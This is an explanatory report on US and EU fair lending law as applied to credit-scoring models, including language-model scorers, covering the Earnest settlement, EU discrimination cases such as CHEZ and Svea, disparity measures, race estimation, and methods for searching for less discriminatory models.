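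Lenders cannot assume that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state disparate-impact rules. ECOA expressly preserves state laws on credit discrimination unless they are inconsistent with it, and the CFPB may not treat a law as inconsistent if it gives applicants greater protection. Executive Order 14281 told the attorney general to examine whether federal law pre-empts state disparate-impact rules, and a December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but neither order can invalidate a state statute unless a court agrees. National banks have an additional argument because federal banking law exempts them from state consumer finance laws that significantly interfere with their powers, though it is uncertain whether a state ban on disparate impact does so.

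### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans and also made personal loans until 2020. The settlement, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the state's allegations. Earnest denied them, and no court ruled on them.

Earnest's software first applied "knockout rules" that refused some applicants automatically, then scored the others. The score determined whether an applicant was approved and at what interest rate. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model, although written policies required senior approval. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm.

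The state objected mainly to an input in the refinancing model called the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often loans associated with a particular college end in default. Earnest gave the rate its own subscore until September 2017, so an applicant with a good income and a clean record could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that using the rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms.

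The attorney general also alleged that one of Earnest's knockout rules risked a disparate outcome by national origin. Until June 2023, Earnest used the rule to refuse anyone without at least a green card before assessing whether they could repay.

According to the allegations, Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact or checked its underwriters' decisions for fair lending problems. Its policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the officer never received any. Earnest also designed a later model for new student loans partly or wholly to replicate decisions from the refinancing business, including any arbitrary ones. A language model could also replicate arbitrary decisions if a lender fine-tunes it on its underwriters' past decisions instead of on whether borrowers repaid.

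The adverse action notices allegedly failed because employees had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out educational factors, even though the models scored them. If the real reason was missing, employees chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes produced none, and an employee then had to infer the scoring model's reason for refusing the applicant without being able to see it. Lenders that make a language model choose from a fixed list of reasons could have the same problem if the list is incomplete.

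Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million. It also agreed to:

- test its models and knockout rules for fair lending problems every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint
- appoint an internal team to oversee its algorithms, and let employees report concerns to it without repercussions
- keep an inventory of each model's algorithm, training data, parameters, dates of use and test results
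- keep records of its underwriting decisions for four years
- use interpretable models for underwriting and be able to check every reason in every notice
- stop using school rank, the Cohort Default Rate and the green-card rule
- report on its compliance to the attorney general, with annual updates for three years

These terms bind only Earnest, but they indicate to other lenders what a state may demand. A lender using a rented language model would have trouble meeting them, because the vendor is unlikely to hand over the training data or the parameters, and few people would call a model with billions of parameters interpretable. The ban on particular inputs would also be harder to apply. Default rates by college are public, so a language model may have learned about them from its training text and could use that information whenever a prompt names the applicant's college.

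The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office presented the case as one about AI in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. But the settlement defines an AI model broadly enough to include any algorithm that makes automated underwriting decisions, and the refinancing model at issue began as a scorecard, with variables and weights chosen by people. The settlement doesn't mention language models. As of early December 2026, no public enforcement action appears to have concerned a language model that scored borrowers.

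It is unclear how the case would go today. The attorney general argued partly that Earnest had violated Massachusetts consumer protection law by violating ECOA, and the CFPB's rule weakens that argument for disparate impact. But the attorney general also argued that using the Cohort Default Rate was unfair and deceptive in itself, and that argument doesn't depend on ECOA. The allegations about inaccurate notices would be as strong as before, since the rule didn't change the notice requirements.

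### What a nationwide lender must still do

Consider a lender that uses one language-model scorer for both mortgages and personal loans in all fifty states:

| Law | Mortgage | Personal loan |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | No disparate-impact claims under the CFPB's rule, but courts may disagree | Same as for mortgages |
| Fair Housing Act | Disparate impact applies | Applies only if the loan is for buying, improving or maintaining a home |
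| State law | Varies, with several states covering disparate impact | Varies, and some states that protect mortgage applicants require intent here |

For mortgages, the lender's position has changed little. It still may not use a model that has an unjustified disparate impact on a group protected by the Fair Housing Act, wherever the borrower lives. The Act doesn't explicitly require lenders to test their models, but a lender has to compare outcomes between groups to know whether it is complying, and it will struggle to defend the model it chose if it hasn't looked at alternatives. It should do both checks before using the model and again whenever it changes the prompt or the vendor updates the model.

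For an ordinary personal loan, no federal agency currently enforces a ban on disparate impact, but the lender still has to comply with state bans in places such as New Jersey and New York. Testing one model to the strictest state's standard is probably cheaper than using a tested model in those states and an untested one elsewhere. With two models, the lender would have to maintain both and switch quickly if a court revived disparate impact claims under ECOA.

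Lenders that test personal loans for disparate impact have to estimate applicants' race, because they generally may not ask about it. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep doing this. It declined because the answer would be too detailed for a regulation and because it has no authority over the other laws involved. However, its rule doesn't prohibit such tests.

Responding to the results is riskier. The Fair Housing Act and some states require a lender to reduce an unjustified disparity, but the CFPB's comment on proxies rules out adding an input in order to favour a protected group. Removing bank transactions that barely improve predictions, as in the earlier example, is easier to defend because the lender can justify the simpler model on business grounds and apply it equally to everyone.

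The end of federal enforcement makes a challenge to a personal-loan model less likely. A refused applicant sees only their own refusal, but proving a disparity requires data on thousands of other applicants. Public data on mortgage applications help with home loans, but no comparable public data exist for personal loans. State attorneys general can demand a lender's records, and may do so long after the decisions. Earnest settled in 2025 over an input it had dropped in 2017, so a lender should keep its test results, prompts and scores for years.

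## Indirect discrimination in EU law

The European Union also prohibits neutral lending practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. This is indirect discrimination under EU law, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. For race, ethnic origin and sex, the ban covers personal loans as well as mortgages. For age, religion and most other characteristics, applicants depend mainly on national law.

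### Direct and indirect discrimination

The Race Equality Directive, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), applies to services available to the public, which include loans. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. A lender can defend such a practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means.

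Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than three years, and this excludes a far larger share of Roma applicants than of other applicants. Avoiding loans that people can't repay is a legitimate aim. The rule is appropriate only if short residence helps to predict default, and necessary only if a less harmful check, such as looking at payment records, wouldn't work.

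That defence isn't available for direct discrimination. The Directive's exceptions concern job requirements and measures to compensate for disadvantage, which wouldn't help a lender justify a refusal.

*Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) prohibits direct and indirect sex discrimination in goods and services, according to the European Parliament's *Equal treatment between women and men*. It has an exception for services offered only or mainly to one sex, but an ordinary lender can't use it.

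Under the Race Equality Directive, an applicant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The lender must then prove that there was none.

### What EU law leaves to the member states

The EU's general ban on discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation covers only employment, according to the Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *European Union Directives on the Prohibition of Discrimination*. Protection on these grounds in lending has therefore depended on the country.

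Lithuanian law protects borrowers against age discrimination, and the country's equality ombudsperson applied it in *Dėl galimos diskriminacijos amžiaus pagrindu atsisakant refinansuoti paskolą tyrimo* (2025). A 76-year-old man had asked the online lender Savy to refinance €4,000 over five years. Savy rejected him at the automated first stage because he was over 75, and no employee assessed his finances. Savy justified the limit by citing rising mortality from the age of 72 and lower incomes in retirement. The ombudsperson found that Savy couldn't refuse him for his age alone without considering his income and debts, but closed the case after Savy dropped the limit and invited him to reapply.

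The Race Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. Language isn't on the EU's list of protected grounds either, though it may count as part of ethnicity, according to the Handbook on European non-discrimination law.

Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive fills some of these gaps. The conditions for getting credit may not discriminate against consumers legally resident in the EU because of their nationality, their place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include age, disability, religion, sexual orientation and language. Like the rest of the Directive, the article takes effect only through national law and doesn't cover mortgages.

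Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria duly justify them. Lenders need that exception because the Charter's list also includes property, and no lender can ignore what an applicant owns. It is less clear how far the exception goes for age, since Savy could have called its mortality statistics objective criteria. Article 6 also doesn't define discrimination or mention indirect discrimination, though courts would probably borrow the definitions in the older directives. "Place of residence" may mean only the country or region where someone lives, in which case it wouldn't cover most scoring by neighbourhood.

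### When the address lowers the score

The leading case on neighbourhoods concerns the electricity supplier CHEZ. In Gizdova mahala, a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, CHEZ had put every meter on pylons six to seven metres up, compared with 1.70 metres in other districts. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, complained that she couldn't read her meter to check her bills.

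In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), an electricity company, CHEZ, had placed meters out of reach in mostly Roma districts to prevent tampering. The CJEU held that Nikolova, who was not Roma, could rely on the Race Equality Directive because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. The practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. In deciding this, the Bulgarian court could take into account that CHEZ did this only in Roma districts and had blamed Roma for most of the tampering. If the court did not find direct discrimination, the practice would still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it.

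Suppose a language-model scorer reads the applicant's address. An application from Gizdova mahala scores 0.58, an otherwise identical application from elsewhere in Dupnitsa scores 0.66, and the cut-off is 0.60. The lender then refuses applicants from the district who would narrowly pass if they lived elsewhere in the town. After *CHEZ*, any of them can complain of discrimination, whether or not they are Roma.

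It is unclear whether this is direct discrimination, because nobody at the lender decided to lower the district's scores. An applicant could argue that the model learned to do so from text about Roma people, so ethnicity determined the score. The applicant's case is stronger if the lender discovers the gap and keeps the model anyway, since the CJEU's test also covers reasons for maintaining a practice. Similar uncertainty about intent could defeat an ECOA claim under the American comment on proxies, but in the EU the applicant can still claim indirect discrimination.

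The lender would then have to justify using the address. The CJEU interprets justification strictly in cases involving ethnic origin, and it did not let CHEZ rely on the claim that tampering was "common knowledge". This is a problem for a lender using a pretrained model, because what the model has learned about a district is largely common knowledge gathered from the internet. The lender would need repayment data showing that the address improves the model's predictions.

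The lender would also need to rerun the model without addresses. If the predictions are just as good, the address isn't necessary. If they are slightly worse, the lender may pass the necessity test, but the CJEU also requires that the disadvantages not be disproportionate to the aim, even when nothing else works as well. CHEZ's case was weaker because most residents had never tampered with a meter. Likewise, most people in a district with many defaults repay their loans.

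The CJEU later limited this protection in *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish lender had asked a car-loan applicant born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity, which it didn't require from people born in the EU. The court found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination, because a country of birth doesn't by itself establish ethnic origin, and the rule didn't single out a particular ethnic group. A lender whose model gives lower scores to all foreign-sounding names might try the same argument, but the argument would probably fail if the lower scores were concentrated on, say, Arabic names.

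### First names and statistics about the sexes

Scoring by sex raises the question of whether a true statistical difference can justify unequal treatment. Directive 2004/113 originally let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged the Belgian law based on this exception, according to the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's summary of the case.

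In *Test-Achats* (Case C‑236/09, 2011), the CJEU struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. It did so on the fairly narrow ground that the Directive aimed at equal premiums and an exception without a time limit could prevent that indefinitely. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that statistics can never justify a difference in treatment. It also concerned insurance premiums and benefits, not loan interest rates.

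Lenders are still in a weak position, because even insurers lost their express exception for statistical differences, and lenders never had one. The Estonian equality commissioner reached much the same conclusion about credit scores in *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026). Someone who had worked on a scoring company's model reported that it gave women higher scores. The company replied that its logistic regression used sex because repayment differed between men and women, that this reduced errors, and that lenders made the decisions. The commissioner rejected the use of sex and advised lenders to drop it and to check their models regularly for discriminatory effects.

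The same reasoning applies when a model infers sex from a first name. If the same application scores 0.62 with the name Anna and 0.58 with the name Jaan, the model is probably responding to sex. This looks like direct discrimination, and the lender can't defend it by showing that women repay more reliably. A lender would have a better chance of justifying the use of occupation, which may correlate with sex but also bears on future income.

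A lender that wants to test the effect of names has to vary sex and ethnicity separately, though leaving first names out of the prompt is simpler. For *Ethnic and gender discrimination in the private rental housing market in Finland* (2017), Öblom and Antfolk sent landlords enquiries under invented names. Landlords replied to about 16% of enquiries under Arabic-sounding male names and 42% of those under Finnish-sounding female names. Comparing only those two groups wouldn't show how much of the gap was due to sex.

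### The Finnish decision

In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. It did not ask about his income. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* explains that, because he had no record of missed payments, an outside scoring service judged him by his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. The service gave each group points according to how common bad credit records were in that group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

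Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, it treated the case as direct discrimination on several grounds at once. It set a fine of €100,000 that Svea would have to pay only if it continued the practice. Svea said it would appeal but never did. Its country manager told MTV Uutiset that other lenders used similar scoring, and the ombudsman who brought the case also believed this.

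The Tribunal treated the four characteristics differently. FIN-FSA (2020), the Finnish financial supervisor, reports that the Tribunal considered using sex prohibited without exception and using native language particularly reprehensible. It thought using age might be acceptable, mainly for young applicants. FIN-FSA recommended that other banks take the decision into account and reminded them that they are responsible for scores they buy from others.

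A language model could reconstruct most of Svea's score from a first name and an address. In Finland, a first name usually reveals sex and often whether someone's family speaks Finnish or Swedish. It also suggests age, because names go in and out of fashion. The address gives the place of residence. A prompt with no field for a protected characteristic could therefore still produce the result that the Tribunal banned.

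A lender that also gives the model the applicant's income and debts is in a better position than Svea because it at least considers the individual, but that would not excuse any use of sex. Using the address could also be a problem. MTV Uutiset reported the ombudsman's warning that scoring by residence can lead to indirect ethnic discrimination.

### Testing without data on ethnicity

To find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group, a lender has to know which applicants belong to that group. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, which is one of the special categories of personal data. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European lender can compare approvals by sex or age group without an Article 9 exception.

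Explicit consent is one exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, but the applicants who consent may differ from those who don't. Estimating ethnicity from names doesn't avoid the ban, because the CJEU held in 2022, in a case about officials' published declarations, that information from which someone can infer a sensitive characteristic gets the same protection as the characteristic itself.

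The AI Act permits some processing of special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The original version of Article 10(5) gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, and only where the processing was strictly necessary. A provider is the company that develops a system or has it developed, so a lender that only used a vendor's finished scorer couldn't rely on the permission.

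The amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, which includes such lenders. The Commission had proposed to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the Council and Parliament kept the stricter standard. The main conditions are that:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- the lender secures the data, limits their reuse and records why it needed them
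- nobody outside gets access to the data
- the lender deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

A lender can comply with the ban on outside access even if it rents the model. It can send the vendor ordinary applications, get the scores back and match them with ethnicity data on its own computers. The Consumer Credit Directive also requires it to keep ethnicity out of the prompt.

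A bigger difficulty is that lenders may not have the data that Article 4a permits them to use. Applicants don't have to state their ethnicity, and several member states don't record it in official statistics. Without this data, lenders can still run paired tests like those in the American audits to see how a model responds to an Arabic name or a Roma district. Such tests wouldn't show whether a neutral input, such as a short credit history, excludes one group more often than another.

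Applicants need such data less. In *CHEZ*, nobody had figures on how many residents of Gizdova mahala were Roma, but it was enough that the area was commonly known as a Roma district. A lender could therefore face a claim without having the data to rebut it.

### EU and US law compared

On paper, the EU's duty is now wider than the American one for ordinary consumer loans. It covers unintended ethnic and sex discrimination in every member state, whereas the CFPB's rule excludes such claims under ECOA and leaves American borrowers to rely on state law. The American test also has no direct counterpart to the EU's final proportionality step. The comparison is closer for mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact by religion and disability throughout the United States, while the EU leaves those grounds to its member states.

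American authorities have done far more to enforce their rules against lenders than European authorities have. In 2013, Ally Financial agreed to pay $98 million in a disparate-impact case under ECOA, after federal agencies found that minority borrowers paid higher dealer mark-ups on car loans. The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest is a more recent example. The three European cases, all of which concerned the open use of sex or age, ended with a conditional fine in Finland, a closed file in Lithuania and an advisory opinion in Estonia. No European court or equality body appears to have held a lender liable for indirect ethnic discrimination by a credit-scoring model.

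## Measuring disparities and finding a fairer model

American and European law can both require a lender to consider whether another model would serve it about as well and harm a protected group less. To find out, the lender has to measure the harm and build other models to compare. The French financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), stresses in a discussion paper that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because discrimination involves a judgement about norms and context.

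### Three measures of disparity

The adverse impact ratio is a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's report on the lending platform Upstart, uses a stricter limit of 0.90. It also requires a statistical test, since a small lender could get a ratio of 0.75 by chance.

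The standardised mean difference suits outcomes other than yes or no, such as interest rates. It is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (how widely the outcome varies across all applicants). If Black borrowers pay 13.5% on average, white borrowers pay 12% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the result is 0.30. Relman Colfax treats values above 0.30 as large enough to matter. A lender can also apply the measure to a language model's raw scores before choosing a cut-off.

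The equal opportunity difference compares groups' approval rates only among applicants who would repay. If the lender approves 55% of the Black applicants who would repay and 65% of the white applicants who would repay, the difference is −10 percentage points. The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate the difference.

These measures can conflict. Suppose 90% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants would repay, and a perfect model approves exactly those people. The equal opportunity difference is zero, but the impact ratio is 0.89, just below Relman Colfax's limit. The firm doesn't adjust the ratio for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate credit factor may have a less discriminatory alternative.

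### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Mortgage lenders collect data on applicants' race, but other US lenders generally may not ask, so they estimate it. The CFPB has relied on a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding in its own supervision and enforcement, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the firm's final report on Upstart. The method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where the applicant lives:

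P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, ignoring other groups. Suppose also that 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans live in the applicant's area. The method multiplies each group's surname share by its area rate, which gives a ratio of 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1. It therefore estimates a two-thirds chance that the applicant is Black. The lender uses this estimate only for testing and must keep it out of the prompt.

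Errors in these estimates often shrink the measured gap. For the lender with true approval rates of 60% for white applicants and 45% for Black applicants, suppose 20% of the applicants it labels as Black are white, and 5% of those it labels as white are Black. If the mislabelled applicants are typical of their own groups, the lender will measure approval rates of 59.25% and 48%. The measured ratio is then 0.81 instead of 0.75, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule when it should fail.

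Mislabelling probably isn't random, though. The method most easily identifies Black applicants who live in mostly Black areas. If the lender approves them less often than other Black applicants, the estimates can exaggerate the gap instead. The estimates are too inaccurate to use for some groups, so Relman Colfax didn't test outcomes for Native American or multiracial applicants.

### Ways to build an alternative

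For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders test their models. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a unit that monitors compliance. Staff typically review each input for links to a protected characteristic and test the riskiest models in more depth, but lenders vary widely in how they search for fairer models. Black and colleagues found that government examinations were the main reason for this work, so lenders may well search less now that several federal agencies have stopped checking for disparate impact.

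The traditional way to find a fairer model is to drop inputs. On a scorecard, the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of the gaps on each input. Suppose white applicants average 30 points more than Black applicants, and 12 of those points come from the age of the oldest account. If the scorecard predicts almost as well without that input, the reduced scorecard is a candidate for the fairer model. With boosted trees, the remaining inputs can make up for a dropped one, so the lender has to retrain the model to see the effect of dropping it. In FinRegLab's tests, automated searches through many models found more accurate options with smaller disparities than this input-by-input approach did.

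Reweighting keeps all the inputs but changes how much each past loan counts in training. Suppose a lender's records cover 800 white borrowers, of whom 720 repaid, and 200 Black borrowers, of whom 160 repaid. Overall, 88% repaid. If repayment were unrelated to race, 176 of the Black borrowers would have repaid, so each of the 160 who did gets a weight of 176/160, or 1.1. Only 24 would have defaulted, so each of the 40 who did gets a weight of 24/40, or 0.6. After the same calculation for white borrowers, the weighted data show no link between race and repayment, so inputs that stand in for race are less useful to the model. However, the model may then underestimate some borrowers' risk.

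A lender can also penalise disparity directly by having the training algorithm minimise

prediction error + λ × disparity

where a larger λ buys a smaller gap at a greater cost in accuracy. Adversarial debiasing is a variant in which a second model tries to guess each applicant's group from the first model's internal representation. The first model pays a penalty when the guesses are good.

Finally, a lender can train many models in the ordinary way and choose among the most accurate ones. Training usually involves randomness, and two models with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes from this that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and businesses should make reasonable efforts to find it.

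In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tried several of these methods on 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe, using surnames and postcodes to estimate which applicants belonged to the disadvantaged group.

| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression, reweighted | 0.723 | 0.85 |
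| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Boosted trees with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighting raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 0.011. The neural network ranked applicants best but had the widest gap, so a lender can't assume that a more powerful model will be fairer.

Alcarva's exact figures may be unreliable. For the plain logistic regression, Alcarva reports a gap of 5.7 percentage points between the groups' approval rates and a ratio of 0.67, which implies rates of only about 17% and 12%. A model that approves so few applicants can't also classify 78.5% of all applicants correctly when only 15.2% default, unless the approval rates and the accuracy figure use different cut-offs. Alcarva also lists a coefficient for the group indicator, despite saying that no group feature was an input.

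### How far the search has to go

Sceptics object that a search for fairer models could go on for ever. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) partly supports this objection. It proves that finding a less discriminatory model without losing accuracy is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. But it also shows that a lender with full information about the population could efficiently find a model very close to the best one.

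A model with a smaller gap need not be less accurate, though lenders may also argue that it always is. Laufer and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of good borrowers a model approves minus a weighted share of the bad borrowers it approves. With equal weights, a perfect model scores 1. Suppose there are 8,000 white applicants, 90% of whom would repay, and 2,000 Black applicants, 80% of whom would. To equalise approval rates, a perfect model would have to refuse 800 of the 8,800 good borrowers, lowering its score to about 0.91. For any model that scores below 0.91, some model with equal approval rates is at least as accurate. Real credit models score far lower, since an AUC of 0.78 typically corresponds to a score of about 0.4.

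The result shows that a trade-off isn't mathematically inevitable. But the equal model may depend on knowing who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues accept that such models aren't always available. A lender can still show that it couldn't find a better model with the data it had.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) describes software that searches linear models, the family that includes scorecards, for the one with the smallest disparity. The model may not refuse a larger share of the applicants who would repay, or approve a larger share of those who would default, than the lender's current model does. The software either returns a fairer linear model that meets both conditions or proves that none exists for that dataset. These conditions protect profits better than a minimum AUC would, because they limit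 errors at the cut-off the lender actually uses. The proof covers only linear models, so a fairer model built from boosted trees could still exist.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) provides a rule for when to stop repeated random retraining. After each new model, the lender calculates an upper limit on the improvement it can expect from training one more, and stops when that improvement would be worth less than the cost of training. On public credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases were tiny after fewer than 10.

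### When the lender must adopt the alternative

Suppose the lender with approval rates of 60% and 45% makes home-improvement loans, which the Fair Housing Act covers. Its search produces a model that approves 58% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84 and the AUC falls from 0.780 to 0.778. The new ratio passes the four-fifths rule but not Relman Colfax's limit of 0.90. The legal question at this stage is whether the alternative serves the lender's business need comparably well, so neither threshold decides the matter.

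The loss of AUC says little about what the alternative would cost. Assume 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants, a gain of 300 on each loan that a borrower repays and a loss of 5,000 on each default. The current model approves 5,700 loans with a default rate of 3% and earns 803,700. The alternative approves 5,620 loans, and its profit depends heavily on how many of them default:

| Default rate under the alternative | Profit | Change |
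|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 790,300 | −1.7% |
| 3.1% | 763,800 | −5.0% |
| 3.5% | 641,900 | −20.1% |

The lender would have a weak case for rejecting the alternative if it reduced profit by 1.7%, and a strong one if it reduced profit by 20%. At 5%, the law is unclear. Hays and colleagues point out that HUD stressed in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that an alternative doesn't fail just because it costs somewhat more.

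According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some lenders use rules of thumb and accept an alternative model if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, falls within the current model's margin of error, or still beats an earlier version's. The hypothetical alternative would pass the first test even if it reduced profit by a fifth, so a lender should also calculate the effect on profit.

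Different approval rates could also change the answer. An alternative that approved 60% and 46% would barely help Black applicants, and the lender would need to check that the improvement wasn't due to chance. Relman Colfax would also reject a model that created a significant new disparity for another group, such as women or older applicants.

### The dispute over Upstart's model

Upstart and its monitor disagreed over exactly this question. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns about Upstart's use of data on applicants' education. The three organisations appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. It found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, but the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. It then searched through combinations of inputs and training settings and focused on two alternatives:

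| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved, figure confidential | At least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of Upstart's lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates treat the current model's predictions as the truth, which tends to make any alternative look worse.

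Relman Colfax measured how much the current model's average error would vary across sets of test data. It considered alternatives acceptable if their average error was within one standard error of the current model's, which was 10 points. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 didn't. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already updated its model.

Upstart rejected this test and instead compares two models directly on the same data, arguing that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. The two approaches can disagree about the invented models. Suppose the current model's AUC on five test samples is 0.772, 0.776, 0.780, 0.784 and 0.788, and the alternative's is 0.002 lower on each. That gap is smaller than the standard error of the current model's average, which is just under 0.003, so the alternative passes the monitor's test. But Upstart can fairly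 call the alternative less accurate, because it did worse on every sample.

Upstart has the better argument about statistics, since a small loss that appears every time is probably real. But the monitor asked whether the loss matters to the business, which is closer to the legal question. It warned that lenders who insist on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, because they have already tuned the current model to do well on that measure. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as the training data but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. (Some of the later data had helped to select its inputs, so this wasn't a clean test.)

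The monitor's range is still an odd measure of what matters, because using 15 test samples instead of five would make it about half as wide without changing what the alternative would cost the business. The two sides never agreed, and the monitorship ended in 2024. Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a ratio falls below 0.90. It planned to reserve adversarial debiasing mainly for ratios below 0.80, citing the technique's operating costs.

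### Searching with a language-model scorer

A lender can run the same kind of search on a language-model scorer by scoring past applications with many versions of it and comparing their AUCs and impact ratios. Most versions need no training, because changing the prompt in effect creates a different model. For example, the lender can leave out the bank transactions, reorder the fields, or change the solved cases in the prompt.

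Because candidate prompts take so little work to produce, a lender can test many and easily be misled by the best result. The prompt with the lowest measured disparity out of 500 will owe part of that result to luck, so the lender has to measure its disparity again on applications that weren't used to choose it. The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues also requires a fixed random procedure for producing candidates. A lender could meet this requirement by drawing solved cases at random from past loans, but not by having an engineer rewrite the prompt after each result.

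Instructions to ignore race are also candidates, though some of them widened the gap in the mortgage audits. Even a successful instruction changes only how the model reacts to signs of race. If one group has lower incomes or shorter credit histories, a model that ignores race completely can still have a ratio of 0.75. Subtracting the model's internal signal for race, the correction that Cook and Kazinnik tested, has the same limit.

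Fine-tuning on past repayments can address both causes, because the lender can reweight the loans or penalise disparity as it would with boosted trees. But training 60 versions of a large language model costs far more than training 60 sets of trees, so a lender could justify trying fewer. The lender can also move the cut-off for everyone. A lower cut-off usually brings the approval rates closer together, but it also approves riskier borrowers.

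A lender that rents its model can't edit internal signals or add a penalty to the training algorithm, but it can use most of the other methods. It controls the inputs, the prompt, the solved cases and the cut-off. If the vendor provides token probabilities, the lender can put the resulting score into its own small logistic regression with a few ordinary characteristics, and reweight that regression's training data. If the vendor offers fine-tuning but doesn't accept weights, repeating cases has nearly the same effect. In the reweighting example, the lender would include 11 copies of each case in which a Black borrower repaid and six of each in which a Black borrower defaulted. For white borrowers, it would include about 10 copies of each repaid case and 12 of each default.

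### Whether the correction is itself disparate treatment

Under US law, a cut-off of 0.60 for white applicants and 0.55 for Black applicants would be disparate treatment, even if the lender meant to reduce a disparity. Alcarva also tested a method that changes borderline decisions based on the applicant's group. It brought the neural network's ratio to 0.81, but an American lender couldn't lawfully use it to correct for race. In the EU, separate cut-offs by ethnicity would probably be direct discrimination.

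Reweighting and penalties are harder to classify because they use race only in training. The finished model gives two applicants with the same data the same score, so a lender can argue that it treats them alike. An opponent can answer that the lender shaped the model to help one group. FinRegLab found in 2023 that lenders hesitated to use some of these techniques without clearer rules. The CFPB's 2026 comment on proxies adds to the legal risk because it also covers proxies meant to help a protected group. A reweighted model with the same inputs contains no new proxy, which gives the lender a reasonable but not certain defence.

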